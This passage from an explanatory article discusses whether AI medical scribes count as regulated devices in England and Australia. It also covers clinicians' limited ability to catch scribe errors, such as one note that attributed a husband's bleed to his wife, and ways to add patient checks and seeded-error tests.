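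Whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends on the country. NHS England considers software that summarises consultations likely to be one, according to Atiku. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's regulator, doesn't consider it one if a professional reviews the summary and the software adds no clinical suggestions. The TGA also treats reminders about potentially missing data as administrative, which would probably cover a fixed checklist. The status of a fact list that grades omissions as critical is less clear, because the software then assesses clinical significance. Whatever the product's status, the TGA holds professionals responsible for verifying what enters the record and tells them to check regularly that the product still performs as expected.

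### Can clinicians do what the rules ask?

These rules make clinicians responsible for a check they can't perform reliably, judging by the experiment with drafted replies. One clinician quoted by Atiku and Olakotan wrote that proofreading is "disincentivized in any model that rewards productivity above everything else". If a hospital pays for speed and a regulator demands accuracy, the clinician's signature mostly determines who is blamed for errors.

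But nobody else on the staff knows what happened in the visit. In another of the Reddit comments, a clinician described seeing a couple after the wife's hospital stay for an orthopaedic problem. The husband had recently had a gastrointestinal bleed, and the scribe's note attributed both conditions to the wife. The clinician wrote that "it all sounded reasonable", and recognised the error only because they had been there. The comments are anonymous and cannot be verified, but the mistake is plausible, and a checker that reads a transcript without reliable speaker labels could easily miss it.

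This is a good reason to have the clinician check the note, but a weaker reason to rely on the clinician alone. It doesn't apply to chart summaries, whose readers may never have met the patient. The patient was also at the visit and may notice errors too. Atiku and Olakotan cite research by Bell and colleagues in which patients found serious errors in their own notes, though patients often have no practical way to get them corrected. A hospital could ask patients to confirm their allergies, medicines and next appointment. In the telephone consultation, this would probably have caught both the missing rash and the wrong day.

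The seeded-error test can show how far a hospital can rely on the clinician's check. If clinicians miss many of the major errors in the time they have, even with the best display available, the hospital can give them more time or have them write the riskiest parts of the note themselves.
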